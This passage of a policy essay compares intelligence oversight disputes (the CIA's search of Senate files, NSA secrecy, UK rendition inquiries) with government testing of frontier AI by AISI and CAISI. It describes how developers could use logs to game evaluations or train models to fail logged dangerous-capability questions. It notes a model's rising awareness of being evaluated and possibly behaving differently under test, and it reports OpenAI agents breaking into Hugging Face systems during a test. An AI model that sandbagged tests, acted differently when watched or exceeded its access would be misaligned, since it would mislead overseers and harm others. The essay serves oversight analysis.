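Feinstein and her vice chairman, Kit Bond, tried to keep the CIA out of the committee's files. In a letter of 2 June 2009 they asked for a stand-alone system with a drive "segregated from CIA networks". The only CIA employees allowed into it would be IT staff, who could not share what they saw. Panetta replied that CIA staff would also need access for tasks such as loading documents. He later wrote that the two sides had agreed on procedures, but investigators never found a signed agreement. The CIA put everyone on one system instead of building the separate network, to make sharing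 documents easier. It used permissions to control who could open what, but its IT staff could see everything on the system.

Each time Senate staff logged in, they clicked "OK" on a warning that the CIA might monitor their use and that they had "no expectation of privacy". The agency recorded nearly everything they did, as it does on its other networks. The monitoring had a legitimate purpose. In the first year, according to the board, it caught two Senate staff members breaking the rules. One later lost their place on the team, and the other had tried to bypass a block on printing a sensitive document.

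### The missing documents and the Panetta Review

In May 2010 the committee's staff noticed that documents they had been using were gone. Feinstein said that CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed IT contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. She said the CIA had withdrawn about 870 documents or pages in February and another 50 in May. The board counted 926 documents, all removed in May, and attributed their removal to a clerical mistake, saying the CIA had released them before screening them for executive privilege. The agency eventually returned most of them.

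The CIA apologised, the White House promised that it wouldn't happen again, and Feinstein put the incident aside. Her staff kept working on the same network. Moving off it would probably have meant fighting for the documents again, so she may have chosen to be lenient for the sake of the study.

Feinstein came away from the episode believing she had an assurance that the CIA would stay out of the committee's files. But the board thought the episode had shown the committee that the CIA and the White House did not consider those files off limits, although it accepted that the White House had ruled out further removals without notice.

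Meanwhile, CIA employees had been summarising the documents for Panetta. They stopped in early 2010, when the Justice Department began its own inquiry. The CIA considered these summaries, now called the Panetta Review, privileged and never meant the committee to have them. The committee's staff found drafts in 2010 with the search tool. Feinstein said that the drafts acknowledged "significant CIA wrongdoing", and that the CIA later removed the staff's access to most of them.

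She did not know whether the CIA had supplied the drafts deliberately, by mistake or through a whistleblower. The search tool may explain how the staff got them. emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015) quotes the inspector general's finding that the tool was "not configured to enforce access rights" from 2009 to April 2013. A Senate staff member alerted the CIA in November 2012 that the tool was indexing the committee's own work. A CIA security team later concluded that one staff member had opened at least 166 of the restricted files and that four colleagues had received copies. An employee who worked on that review couldn't say how the first person had found the folder.

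The drafts became important in June 2013, when the CIA formally disputed parts of the Senate study. Feinstein said the agency had conceded some of the disputed points in its own summaries. Staff then took a printed portion of the drafts to the committee's safe on Capitol Hill. Under the 2009 letters, CIA reviewers were supposed to check documents before they left the building. Staff skipped that step and blacked out the names and prison locations themselves. Feinstein defended this as lawful and necessary, since documents had vanished before and the CIA had destroyed its interrogation tapes. Staff made the copy because they didn't trust the CIA, which would later treat it as evidence of a security breach.

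### Three searches and a criminal referral

In November 2013 the committee asked the CIA for the complete Panetta Review. The request made a CIA lawyer suspicious, as did similar wording in a draft of the study and a Senate staff member's remark about having "seen the real response". The agency refused the request on 8 January 2014. Its employees then examined the committee's side of the network three times:

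1. On about 9 and 10 January, IT staff searched for file names used in the review and found them on the majority staff's drives.
2. From 10 January, the lawyer asked the team that monitors CIA networks whether Senate staff had opened or printed the files. The written instructions limited the team to the folder in question and warned against a "fishing expedition".
3. From 15 January, a team from the CIA's Office of Security ran a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The board put the number at five, none of them about substantive matters.

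Brennan had ordered a halt on the evening of 14 January, before the email search began. According to Buckley's public summary, the Office of Security didn't know about the order. The board found that the official in charge thought the order applied only to a joint investigation that Brennan was proposing to the committee.

The security team relied largely on records the monitoring system had already collected, so it could reconstruct emails without opening the committee's drive. The CIA had justified the monitoring as protection against spies and leaks, but once the records existed, its employees could use them to look into the committee staff who were investigating the agency.

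Brennan told Feinstein about the search on 15 January. She refused the joint investigation and sent him 12 questions about who had authorised the search and on what legal basis. He had not answered them by 11 March, when she made her speech. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2014) reminded him in a letter that it had voted two days after the speech to demand answers.

On 7 February the CIA's acting general counsel had also reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department, saying they might have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, by exploiting a flaw in the software. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme from 2004 to 2009, and his name appears more than 1,600 times in the Senate study. Feinstein called the referral a "potential effort to intimidate this staff". An executive order requires the CIA to report possible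 crimes, but Buckley found that the facts didn't support this report. Buckley also understood that the acting general counsel had already withdrawn from interrogation matters when he filed it, but the acting general counsel told the board that he withdrew only after Feinstein's speech.

### Apology without discipline

Brennan defended the CIA's conduct for months. Dilanian (2014) reported that Brennan changed course on 31 July, when the inspector general's conclusions became public, and apologised to the committee's leaders. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found that two lawyers and three IT employees had "improperly accessed or caused access" to the committee's drives. In a letter quoted in VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*, Brennan conceded the improper access but described it as part of "a limited search for CIA privileged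 documents".

The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. A Senate aide told PBS that this was partly because the computers were on a CIA network that the agency was entitled to monitor. The board made a similar argument, that Senate staff had consented to some monitoring whenever they clicked through the login warning. The terms that allowed the monitoring therefore helped protect the people who did it.

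The board recommended in November 2014 that the CIA discipline none of the five. It disagreed with Buckley on most of the main points in his full report, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014).

| Point in dispute | Inspector general | Accountability board |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the committee's drive was off limits | The 2009 letters created a "common understanding" that only IT administrators could enter it, to run the network | There was no clear agreement, and the CIA had often searched the drive for its own documents |
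| The five employees' conduct | Improper | Reasonable; only the reading of emails was wrong, and none of the five had ordered it |
| Brennan's part in the second search | No evidence that he ordered it, or knew of it when it began | The lawyer reasonably believed that Brennan wanted it; the two misunderstood each other |
| Source of the accusation against Senate staff | Inaccurate information from the two lawyers | The security team's findings |
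| IT employees' answers to investigators | Not candid | No good evidence of evasion; investigators asked general questions and kept poor records |

The board was right that the missing agreement mattered. It also found that in January 2011 a Senate staff member had asked the CIA to search the committee's side for missing documents. But a search made at the staff's request is very different from one made without telling them. The board's position on ownership is also hard to reconcile with the CIA's own court filing, which called the staff's work "the property of the Committee", as Wyden (2014) pointed out in *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee*.

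Both investigations came from inside the CIA. Buckley worked there and still contradicted the position its director had taken for months, so an overseer inside the executive branch doesn't always defer. The board reported to Brennan, whose own instructions were part of the dispute.

### What the CIA gained from running the network

Because the CIA ran the computers, it could see what Senate staff looked for, remove what they had found, and use records of their work to accuse them of a crime. The staff couldn't monitor the CIA in the same way. They discovered the removals in 2010 because they noticed gaps, and they might never have learned of the CIA's search if Brennan hadn't told Feinstein.

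None of this made the report favorable to the CIA. The committee approved a 6,300-page version in December 2012, well after the removals but more than a year before the search. Its staff had concluded that the interrogations were much harsher than the CIA had told Congress, and that CIA officers had given the Justice Department inaccurate information. After the search, Feinstein pressed for the report's release, and its findings became public in 2014. If anything, the CIA's conduct seems to have pushed the committee away from the agency's interests rather than capturing it.

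The surveillance may still have done harm that nobody can measure. Staff who know their searches are recorded might avoid some of them, or write less freely to one another. The staff had a powerful senator to defend them in public, whose committee could issue subpoenas. A junior official at AISI or CAISI couldn't count on similar protection.

### What a developer can see of a test

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, a connection to the developer's own servers. This means every prompt goes to the company whose model is being tested. Encryption protects the prompts in transit, but the server normally has to decrypt them to produce an answer.

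The developer can therefore record the prompts and answers, when each request arrived, and which account sent it. It can see more when the model uses tools. In a simulated network attack like AISI's, for example, the tester's software runs the model's commands and sends the results back in the next prompt, so the developer's logs would accumulate details of the simulated network. The tester can keep its scoring rules and conclusions on its own machines, though a developer with the full transcript could often guess them.

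A developer reading such logs would also learn which risks worry the testers and how much progress they have made, giving it time to prepare a rebuttal before the report arrives. A developer that recognises the testers' account could, in principle, connect it to a more cautious version of the model than customers will get. Testers can't easily verify which version is answering them.

The developer could also train the model on the test. This is partly the purpose of safeguard testing, in which AISI finds attacks that work and the developer fixes the weakness. But a fix may cover only the prompts in the logs. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40 of a tester's 50 attacks succeed. The developer trains the model to refuse those 50 prompts, and only 5 succeed on a retest, so the success rate appears to have fallen from 80 percent to 10. The tester then writes 50 new attacks of the same kinds,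 and 35 succeed. The true rate is about 70 percent, and most of the apparent improvement came from training the model on the test prompts.

Testers can guard against this by keeping some prompts back for the retest. But each prompt is new to the developer only once, because the developer's logs record it when testers use it. Writing new prompts takes time and skilled people, and both are scarce during a short testing window.

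A developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could train its model to fail the logged questions while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. But suspiciously good behaviour doesn't prove that the developer cheated, because a model may learn to recognise tests, and perhaps to behave differently in them, even if no developer has copied a tester's prompts. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's explicit mentions of being evaluated rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one phase of training.

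### Why developers keep logs

A developer that gave testers access and kept no records would be careless. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks of outside access, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. These include theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after a test has ended. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the paper, and Google supported the work. It covers private evaluators and excludes government regulators, but many of the same risks apply to AISI and CAISI. A stolen government password might even be more valuable to a criminal if it gave access to a helpful-only model.

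Logs can show that someone is using a tester's account at strange hours or sending far more requests than the test needs. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend activity logging, along with a quick way to cut off access, and note that leaked access keys can stay valid for months.

Logs can also help overseers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident using transcripts of the agents' activity. The first set had limitations, so they had to ask OpenAI for a fuller one, and they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Like the committee's staff at the CIA, they depended on the organisation they were investigating for evidence.

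### Protecting testers' work

The simplest protection is a contract that limits how long the developer may keep a tester's prompts, who may read them and whether the developer may train on them. None of the published terms described earlier contains such a limit for AISI or CAISI, although unpublished contracts may. The protections listed in Executive Order 14409 mostly concern the developer's secrets held by the government. Retention limits are also hard to check from outside. A tester could plant an invented fact in its prompts and ask the developer's next model about it, but the model might fail to reproduce the fact even if it had been trained on those prompts.

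If the model runs on government computers, the developer doesn't have to see the prompts. The American framework reportedly has the government store the models it reviews. That would reverse the arrangement at the CIA, since the overseer would run the network and hold the developer's secrets. The government would need suitable hardware and probably the developer's engineers to run the model, and it would take on the risk of theft. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the developer keeps any connection to the model during a test.

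Control of notes matters most when evaluators work inside a company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could issue the evaluators' computers, monitor whether they stay within the agreed scope, and have lawyers review their notes or place the notes in escrow with a third party. These measures make leaks less likely, but a company whose lawyers read an evaluator's notes may know the findings before the evaluator has finished, much as the CIA could see the committee's drafts. The paper also recommends that evaluators keep editorial control of their reports, which protects the conclusions but not the work that leads to them. It describes a more balanced arrangement for European Central Bank inspectors, who must be given a lockable office and read-only access to systems by the bank they are inspecting.

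No case of a developer using its logs against AISI or CAISI is widely known. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because testers can rarely see what a developer does with its records. Brennan told two senators about the CIA's search, and after the press reported it in March 2014, one of them could give a full account on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protected her from prosecution for what she said. An AI tester who discovered something similar might need the developer's consent to reveal it.

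## Overseers who could not tell the public what they knew

Newspapers had already reported the CIA's search when Feinstein told the Senate about it. Two other Democrats on her committee, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, had earlier spent years unable to discuss a programme the government had not acknowledged, the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. USA Today had reported such collection in 2006, but officials had never confirmed it or disclosed its legal basis. The two senators thought the public would object if it learned the truth, and they hinted at this as strongly as they believed the rules allowed. CAISI's testers, by contrast, stopped publishing their findings in June 2026 because the White House reportedly told them to.

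### A secret reading of a public law

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court to order companies to hand over records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court treated all of a phone company's call records as relevant, because investigators might have to search the whole set to find a suspect's contacts. The companies then sent the NSA daily records of which numbers had called which, when and for how long, but not of what anyone said. Most people reading the law would have thought it covered only the records of particular suspects.

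Section 215 of the Patriot Act was about to expire in May 2011. On 26 May, Wyden warned the Senate that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Udall said they would be alarmed. The two senators had proposed an amendment criticising secret interpretations of public laws, but dropped it after Feinstein promised hearings. The Senate voted 72 to 23 that day to extend Section 215 for four years.

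Wyden and Udall could speak more freely to other senators than Rockefeller could in 2003, because the Justice Department had prepared a classified paper on the programme for members to read before the vote. Later in 2011, a Justice Department spokesman said the department had not implemented Section 215 under secret legal opinions of its own. This was narrowly true, because the secret opinions came from the court. Wyden and Udall complained that the statement was very misleading, but they couldn't explain why in public.

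The warnings prompted the New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union to sue in 2011 for documents on the secret interpretation. A judge ruled against the newspaper the following year. The senators had more success in private with a separate programme that collected email records in bulk. They later said that they had spent much of 2011 asking officials to show that the programme worked, and that the officials couldn't and shut it down. Anyone who judged the senators by visible results would have missed this success.

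### Clapper's answer

On 12 March 2013, at a public hearing, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied. When Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly."

Wyden said he had sent Clapper the question a day earlier and had given him a chance to correct the answer afterwards. Clapper later wrote that his staff had soon admitted the mistake to Wyden's staff, but that he couldn't correct it publicly while the programme was classified. So for nearly three months Wyden knew that the public record was false and that Clapper's office was aware of it.

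Clapper could have offered to answer in a closed session, though his defenders thought the question unfair because an honest "yes" would have revealed a secret. His explanations also changed. In June he said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could, which implies that he chose it deliberately. He then apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had been thinking of a different programme.

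On 5 June 2013, the Guardian published a secret court order that proved the phone records programme existed. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given the order to journalists. Snowden has called Clapper's testimony his breaking point, but he had first contacted one of the journalists in December 2012, before Clapper testified.

Once the government had acknowledged the programme, its opponents could challenge it more easily. A federal privacy board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court held in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, and Congress ended the practice a month later.

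### Immunity and the committee's vote

Wyden could probably have described the programme on the Senate floor without going to prison. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members of Congress may not be questioned "in any other Place" for what they say in either House, which makes them immune from prosecution for their speeches there. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court applied the clause to Senator Mike Gravel, who had read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its public record. The court held that the clause protected this, and that it protected an aide who helped him for anything it would have protected Gravel for doing himself. But it did not cover Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers, and it would not protect a senator who leaked a secret to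 a newspaper.

The immunity applies only outside Congress. The Senate can still punish its own members, and the resolution that created the SSCI, Senate Resolution 400, sets out how they may disclose secrets:

1. Any member of the committee may ask it to vote on disclosing information, and it must meet to vote within five days.
2. If a majority votes for disclosure and the executive branch wants the information kept secret, the committee notifies the president.
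3. The president has five days to object personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
4. If the president objects, the committee or the Senate's leaders can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it behind closed doors.

A member who discloses the information without such a vote faces an ethics investigation and may lose the committee seat or be expelled from the Senate.

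Either senator could have forced the committee to vote, but neither is known to have done so. They would almost certainly have lost, because they needed eight of the committee's fifteen votes and both Feinstein and the senior Republican, Saxby Chambliss, supported the programme. Even in October 2013, after months of public anger, the committee voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have preserved bulk collection.

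The remaining option was a floor speech, but Wyden said in 2013 that Senate rules had barred him from giving specifics. Exposing one programme could also have led to his removal from the committee, and he would then have learned nothing about the next. This incentive is close to the one in the worked example, except that the other senators, rather than the NSA, controlled the penalty.

Udall's last weeks in office are a small test of this explanation. After he lost his seat in the November 2014 election, he had almost no future access to protect, and he said more than he had before. On 10 December he described conclusions of the still classified Panetta Review on the Senate floor, and the Senate did not punish him. Feinstein had already mentioned the review in public, so this was less risky than revealing an unknown programme would have been.

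Both men disputed the NSA's account for years, so none of this amounts to deference to the agency. The majority of the committee, who accepted the programme, are a better candidate for deference, although they may have accepted it because they believed it worked.

### The instruction to CAISI

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. It named only one of those officials, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government.

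The usual explanation is security. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal tied the instruction to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But the Journal quoted no official who gave that reason. Some of its sources saw a struggle for control, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing and the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

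All the sources for the instruction were unnamed "people familiar with the matter". Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied it, and said that the whole administration was "working closely together". Later accounts are not all independent confirmation, because members of Congress who asked about the instruction cited the Journal. The unnamed sources said that White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. If so, the web page was not removed as part of routine maintenance.

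Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA in testing but asked the two men to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The title of his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) is blunter than his letter. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had steered American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Both CAISI reports he cited were about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

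In August a group of senators wrote to the White House and several departments about the export controls on Anthropic's models. They accepted that the security concerns might have been real. But in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they said the executive must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress delegated to it. They also called for a clear public framework in the letter, which Senator Warner's office (2026) released.

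On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify blocking CAISI's reports, removing the page about its agreements and replacing its directors (Khanna, 2026). He gave Lutnick until 1 September to reply.

### What CAISI published anyway

CAISI still made some findings public. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), nine days after completing it. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning its Chinese developer has published the files needed to run it. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model when the model came out, and found that its safeguards would let it help people develop cyber exploits, programs attackers use to take advantage of software flaws.

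Six days later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a joint test of another Chinese model, made by Moonshot AI. Both sets of testers could use it without a confidential agreement, because Moonshot had already released it. Some of the results were:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a simulated 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
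| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model gained the power to run any code it liked on the target | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Score on a public benchmark of exploit development | 32% | 24% | Shown only in a chart |

The assessment gave fairly precise results for the American models but did not name them in its text, so a business could not tell from the results which one to worry about. Four closed models already on sale had completed the network attack, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten.

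Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on how Chinese models censor answers and repeat government propaganda, although the administration's AI Action Plan had told it to study this. CAISI's published key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capability and safeguards but don't mention censorship. Protecting American developers would hardly explain that omission.

In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That was not true of the whole period since June, because CAISI published two assessments in July. But in late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the only item under news on CAISI's page, according to NIST. Either the White House had allowed exceptions for Chinese models or it had relaxed the instruction without announcing it.

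### Whether publication helps attackers

The security argument for secrecy is strong when testers find ways around a model's safeguards that the developer hasn't yet fixed. Even from a score alone, an attacker could learn which model to try first, and a foreign government might learn how far American cyber capabilities had advanced. The Associated Press compared AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results officials publish to improve safety. The comparison is imperfect because a good crash rating doesn't help someone cause a crash.

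But the July assessments don't fit this argument well. CAISI publicly reported that two Chinese models would help develop exploits. Their developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and CAISI noted that anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can get around its safeguards. If public warnings help attackers at all, they should help them in this case. A criminal who reads about a flaw in an unreleased American model can't use the model yet, and the developer still has time to fix the flaw.

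CAISI was probably still right to publish. Attackers can ask a free model for help and see whether it complies, while a hospital or small business choosing software may have no one able to run that test. The assessment also helped these readers understand some limits of its results. For example, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

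Most of the security case therefore supports withholding methods and delaying publication until the developer has had time to fix the problems. It is a much weaker reason to withhold every assessment of American models, including those already on sale. AISI kept publishing during the same months. Officials may know of a danger that would justify withholding all the assessments, but they haven't described one publicly, even in general terms.

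### Who runs the testing office

CAISI had little protection from political pressure even before the halt. Collin Burns was removed in April 2026 after four days as director, and some officials told the Journal the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on using its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

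Burns's successor, Chris Fall, confirmed on 20 July that he was leaving after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gave no reason. Khanna's letter calls his departure a resignation on one page and an ousting by the White House on the next, so the letter is poor evidence that anyone forced him out.

White House officials were apparently involved in running CAISI before they told it to stop publishing. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with him, according to an account by The Information, which CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed in October. The account also described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

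Two former officials told Associated Press in November about the informal reporting line to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at CAISI. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The two accounts are consistent, though they may describe the same plan at different stages.

Supporters of the change hope that working closer to the president will bring CAISI more prominence and money. Their hope has some basis, because Transformer found that CAISI had little influence over the decision to block Anthropic's models. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. An informal reporting line makes such interference hard to trace, because officials needn't leave a written order that Congress could ask to see.

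Developers could also influence CAISI through the officials above it, without threatening its access. The Brennan Center points out that they can take their case directly to Trump, and that some have made sizable donations to him or to projects connected with him. But no evidence has emerged that a developer asked for the halt. OpenAI, which lobbied on CAISI's behalf, had publicly called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's report. The halt therefore doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture by the developers, because that standard requires proof that the industry acted with intent.

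### Contract, classification and political instruction

An overseer may keep quiet because of a contract, classification rules or an order from a superior, and the silence looks the same to outsiders in each case.

| Source of silence | Who imposes it | Who can lift it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer, through nondisclosure terms | The developer | Tests of unreleased models; neither case here shows it at work |
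| Classification | The executive branch | The executive branch, or the SSCI and the Senate under Resolution 400 | Wyden and Udall |
| Political instruction | The tester's own government | The same officials, or their successors | The June 2026 halt |

A contract can't explain the whole halt. The instruction reportedly covered all of CAISI's model assessments, and CAISI doesn't need a Chinese developer's consent to describe a model that anyone can download. Classification doesn't explain it either. CAISI's list of tasks includes leading "unclassified evaluations", and no report suggested that officials had classified the assessments they held back. They may classify future assessments, because the June order sets up a classified benchmark.

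It is harder to explain why the Kimi K3 assessment left American models unnamed. The testers examined these models with system-level safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help, so nondisclosure terms may have prevented them from naming the models. Officials may also have told them not to, or they may have left the names out to avoid annoying companies whose next models they wanted to see. Only in the last case would the testers have been deferring to the developers.

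A CAISI employee who disagreed with the halt would have fewer options than Wyden did. The Speech or Debate Clause doesn't protect staff of an executive agency, and they have no procedure like the one in Resolution 400 for requesting a vote on publication. Federal whistleblower law protects employees who reveal a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but generally not if another law forbids the disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal companies' confidential information without authorisation. An employee could probably tell the public about a political order to suppress a report, but would take a serious legal risk by publishing the results of a confidential test.

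## Access refused or withdrawn

In 2007 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) reported that it had found no evidence of British complicity in extraordinary rendition. A court case later revealed that the committee had not seen some of the most important documents. The committee returned to the subject with stronger legal powers, but abandoned that inquiry in 2018 because ministers wouldn't let it question the officers it wanted. Similarly, in September 2026 AISI did not get access to one of the most powerful American models before its release.

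### What the ISC did not see in 2007

Rendition means moving a detainee from one country to another outside the normal legal process. The committee called it "extraordinary" if the detainee faced a real risk of torture or cruel treatment. Its July 2007 report, *Rendition*, included the case of Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain. Pakistani authorities arrested him in April 2002, and an MI5 officer questioned him in Karachi the following month. Mohamed said he was then flown to Morocco and tortured there. He later spent more than four years at Guantánamo Bay.

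The committee thought it regrettable that MI5 had not asked the Americans for assurances about Mohamed's treatment. It also said it could not confirm his account of what happened after he left Pakistan.

In 2008 Mohamed was facing charges before an American military commission, and his lawyers asked the High Court in London for documents that might help his defence. The case brought to light 42 American intelligence documents held by the British agencies. The ISC had not received them, apparently because earlier searches had missed them. The judges concluded that the British government's role had been "far beyond that of a bystander or witness".

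In February 2010 the Court of Appeal made the government publish seven paragraphs summarising some of this material. The paragraphs showed that, before MI5's officer met Mohamed, American officials had told the agency they were depriving him of sleep, shackling him and playing on his fear of disappearing.

The committee may have been honest when it said it had found no evidence, but MI5 had searched its own files and the committee could not check the search. Mohamed's lawyers also depended on the government for documents, but their client had a pressing reason to keep asking, and judges could order disclosure. The 2007 failure therefore looks more like ignorance than deference, although a more suspicious committee might have asked how MI5 had searched.

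### The officers the committee could not question

The committee took up the subject again in December 2013, after the government had closed a judge-led inquiry early. By then, the new Justice and Security Act had strengthened the committee's right to documents. The committee reviewed about 40,000 documents and took about 50 hours of oral evidence.

The resulting report, published in June 2018, was very different from the 2007 one. It recorded 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. In 28 cases the agencies had suggested or planned rendition operations, or agreed to ones proposed by others. British personnel had witnessed mistreatment in 13 cases.

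The committee wanted to question individual officers because documents couldn't show what they had understood at the time. Theresa May's government refused to let it question those who had been junior at the time, and restricted the evidence that others could give. The committee decided that it could not produce an authoritative account under these restrictions, so it ended the inquiry and published what it had.

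The government's position has a reasonable basis, since senior officials normally answer to Parliament for their departments and junior staff may have been following orders. But senior officials often can't say what happened in an interrogation room in Karachi. In July 2019 ministers also decided against a new judge-led inquiry.

The refusal did not make the committee deferential, at least in public. It said plainly who had stopped it, and could risk doing so because an act of Parliament gave it most of its access. But the refusal stood, and an overseer that abandons an inquiry in protest also stops asking awkward questions.

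### The British AI institute's first gap

AISI's access was incomplete from the start. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* reported that Google DeepMind was the only one of four leading developers to have given the institute anything close to pre-release access. OpenAI and Meta had not, according to unnamed people close to the matter. Anthropic, which had released new models that March, had not either.

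The companies' replies varied. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and Anthropic said it was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies should not have to satisfy a separate tester in every country, and he regarded the American institute as Meta's main partner. Google DeepMind said the British institute had access to some of its most capable models.

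Clark's explanation was probably sincere, because Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, though bad publicity may also have contributed to that decision. Retaliation probably didn't cause the gap in access, since the institute had published hardly anything critical of a named company's model by then. Developers had not yet arranged to provide the access the government thought they had promised.

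### Export controls on Anthropic's models

By 2026 AISI was testing most of the leading models before release. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

Earlier that month the US government had imposed export controls on the two Anthropic models, which effectively barred foreign users from them. The government said it feared a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic saw the weakness as a narrow, potential one, but suspended both models for all users. A speaker in the Lords debate said President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links to its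 earlier coverage of the episode.

The suspension also affected people who used the models for defence. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that security leaders asked for the controls to be lifted because they put defenders at a disadvantage.

To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to its models. A developer can usually refuse a tester with few consequences, but refusing here might have kept two of Anthropic's products off the market. A government that controls a company's sales can evidently bargain for access even if no law gives testers a right to it.

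That leverage is much less useful to a tester than a legal right, because Anthropic offered the access to the government as a whole, not to CAISI in particular. The controls also interfered with other governments' testing. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the controls complicated months of negotiations between Anthropic and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The US later eased them, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain.

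### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations find and fix security flaws. By 10 September the Financial Times had reported that AISI did not receive the model for testing before release, although comparable American organisations did. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That claim conflicts with Politico's account of 2024, but it may be true of the period since the tests became routine.

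AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP and chair of the House of Commons business committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes his main point, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access". De Zoete added that AISI talked to Anthropic daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

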